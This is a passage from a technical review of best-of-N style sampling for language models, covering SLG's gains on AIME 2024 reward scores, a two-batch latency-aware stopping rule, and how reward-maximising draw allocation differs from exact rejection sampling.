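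Li and colleagues also analyze a case in which the openings' mean rewards and the completions' rewards are both Gaussian. For large enough N, SLG does at least as well as best-of-N with N^(1+γ) draws. The exponent γ depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations and peaks at 1/8 when they are equal. At that peak, N = 1,000 would correspond to about 2,400 draws. If all openings are equally good, or if the opening fully determines the reward, γ is zero and SLG gains nothing.

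The experiments defined an opening as the first 100 tokens of a solution. The sums of the best reward-model scores on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths competition, with 1,000 completions per problem, were as follows.

| Base model | Best-of-N | SLG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92.9 | 120.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 247.1 | 256.0 |

SLG was ahead at every budget on this test and on two others. With the Llama model and 500 completions, it scored 91.2, against 61.5 for a version that chose the opening with the highest mean reward. This supports looking at the tail of each opening's rewards. Li and colleagues state that SLG needs half the budget to match best-of-1,000 with the Qwen model. But the scores they give for that claim, 338.1 and 337.9, don't agree with the 247.1 they report for best-of-1,000 on the same test.

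These are reward-model scores, not counts of correct answers. Because of overoptimisation, a search that finds higher scores may not solve more problems. The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. At every budget in the main experiments, it first drew m complete answers and kept the openings of the K highest-scoring ones, so some of the gain may come from this selection.

### Waiting for the next draw

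A sampler that checks its results more often between draws needs fewer draws, but draws that depend on earlier results cannot run in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, measure this tradeoff for continuous rewards, using an output's rank among the base model's outputs instead of its raw score.

The average rank of best-of-N's output equals its win rate, N/(N + 1). A sampler that draws one output at a time can stop at the first with a rank above some threshold u. It takes 1/(1 − u) draws on average and returns an average rank of (1 + u)/2. It matches the average rank of best-of-40 with an average of 20.5 draws, 49 per cent fewer. But if every draw takes five seconds and the server can run 40 at once, the average wait rises from five seconds to more than 100.

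Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches. If the best output so far has rank u, a second batch of N outputs raises the best rank by an average of

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With 20 more draws, the expected gain in rank is 0.15 if the best rank so far is 0.80 and 0.02 if it is 0.95. The rule draws a second batch when the expected gain is worth more than the draws and the expected wait. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, so a busy server makes a second batch less likely.

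In simulations, the rule saved an average of 10 per cent of the draws needed to match best-of-40 across 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, when waiting time was not counted. With the true ranks, it would have saved 25 per cent, so errors in the estimated reward distribution eliminated more than half of the possible saving. The next table shows the saving in the total of draws and waiting time, with waiting time converted into draws.

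| Cost of one second's wait | Waiting time independent of batch size | Partly proportional to it | Fully proportional to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 draws | 0.5% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| 100 draws | 0.0% | 2.6% | 28.2% |

When a whole batch runs in parallel, a second batch doubles the wait, so the user may as well draw everything at once. Adaptive batches save the most time when the server must generate outputs one after another, because a smaller first batch then finishes sooner. These results assume that the first batch's speed exactly predicts the second's, and Jacobson and colleagues have not tested the rule on a live server.

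Ranks avoid the problem of comparing raw scores across prompts, but they also remove differences in difficulty. Every prompt has the same uniform reward distribution on this scale, so the rule responds to an unlucky first batch rather than a hard prompt. AdaBoN, by contrast, needs several prompts to choose between. With only one, it always spends the whole remaining budget on that prompt, so, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, it returns what best-of-N would but takes twice as long.

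### Total reward and the ideal aligned model

A division that maximises total reward does not sample from each prompt's ideal aligned model. The earlier example can be extended by adding a third prompt, which gets a good answer once in 10,000 draws, and raising the total to 30 draws. If every prompt must get at least one draw, the split with the most expected good answers is 6, 23 and 1. The third prompt would get a second draw only after the hard prompt had received more than 120 draws.

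Exact rejection sampling at α = 0.2 divides its queries very differently.

| Base success rate | Average draws | Success rate of the ideal aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 17.7 | 0.89 |
| 0.0001 | 146 | 0.015 |

It uses 88 per cent of its draws on the prompt where it almost always returns a bad answer. For a user who wants as many good answers as possible, most of those draws are wasted. But the reward-maximising split aligns the three prompts to different degrees. Its success rates correspond to an α of 0.24 for the first and 0.27 for the second, while the third gets an ordinary draw from the base model.

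With AdaBoN, the strength of alignment for a prompt also depends on the other prompts in its batch. The same prompt gets more draws when the others have little left to gain than when their scores are still rising.
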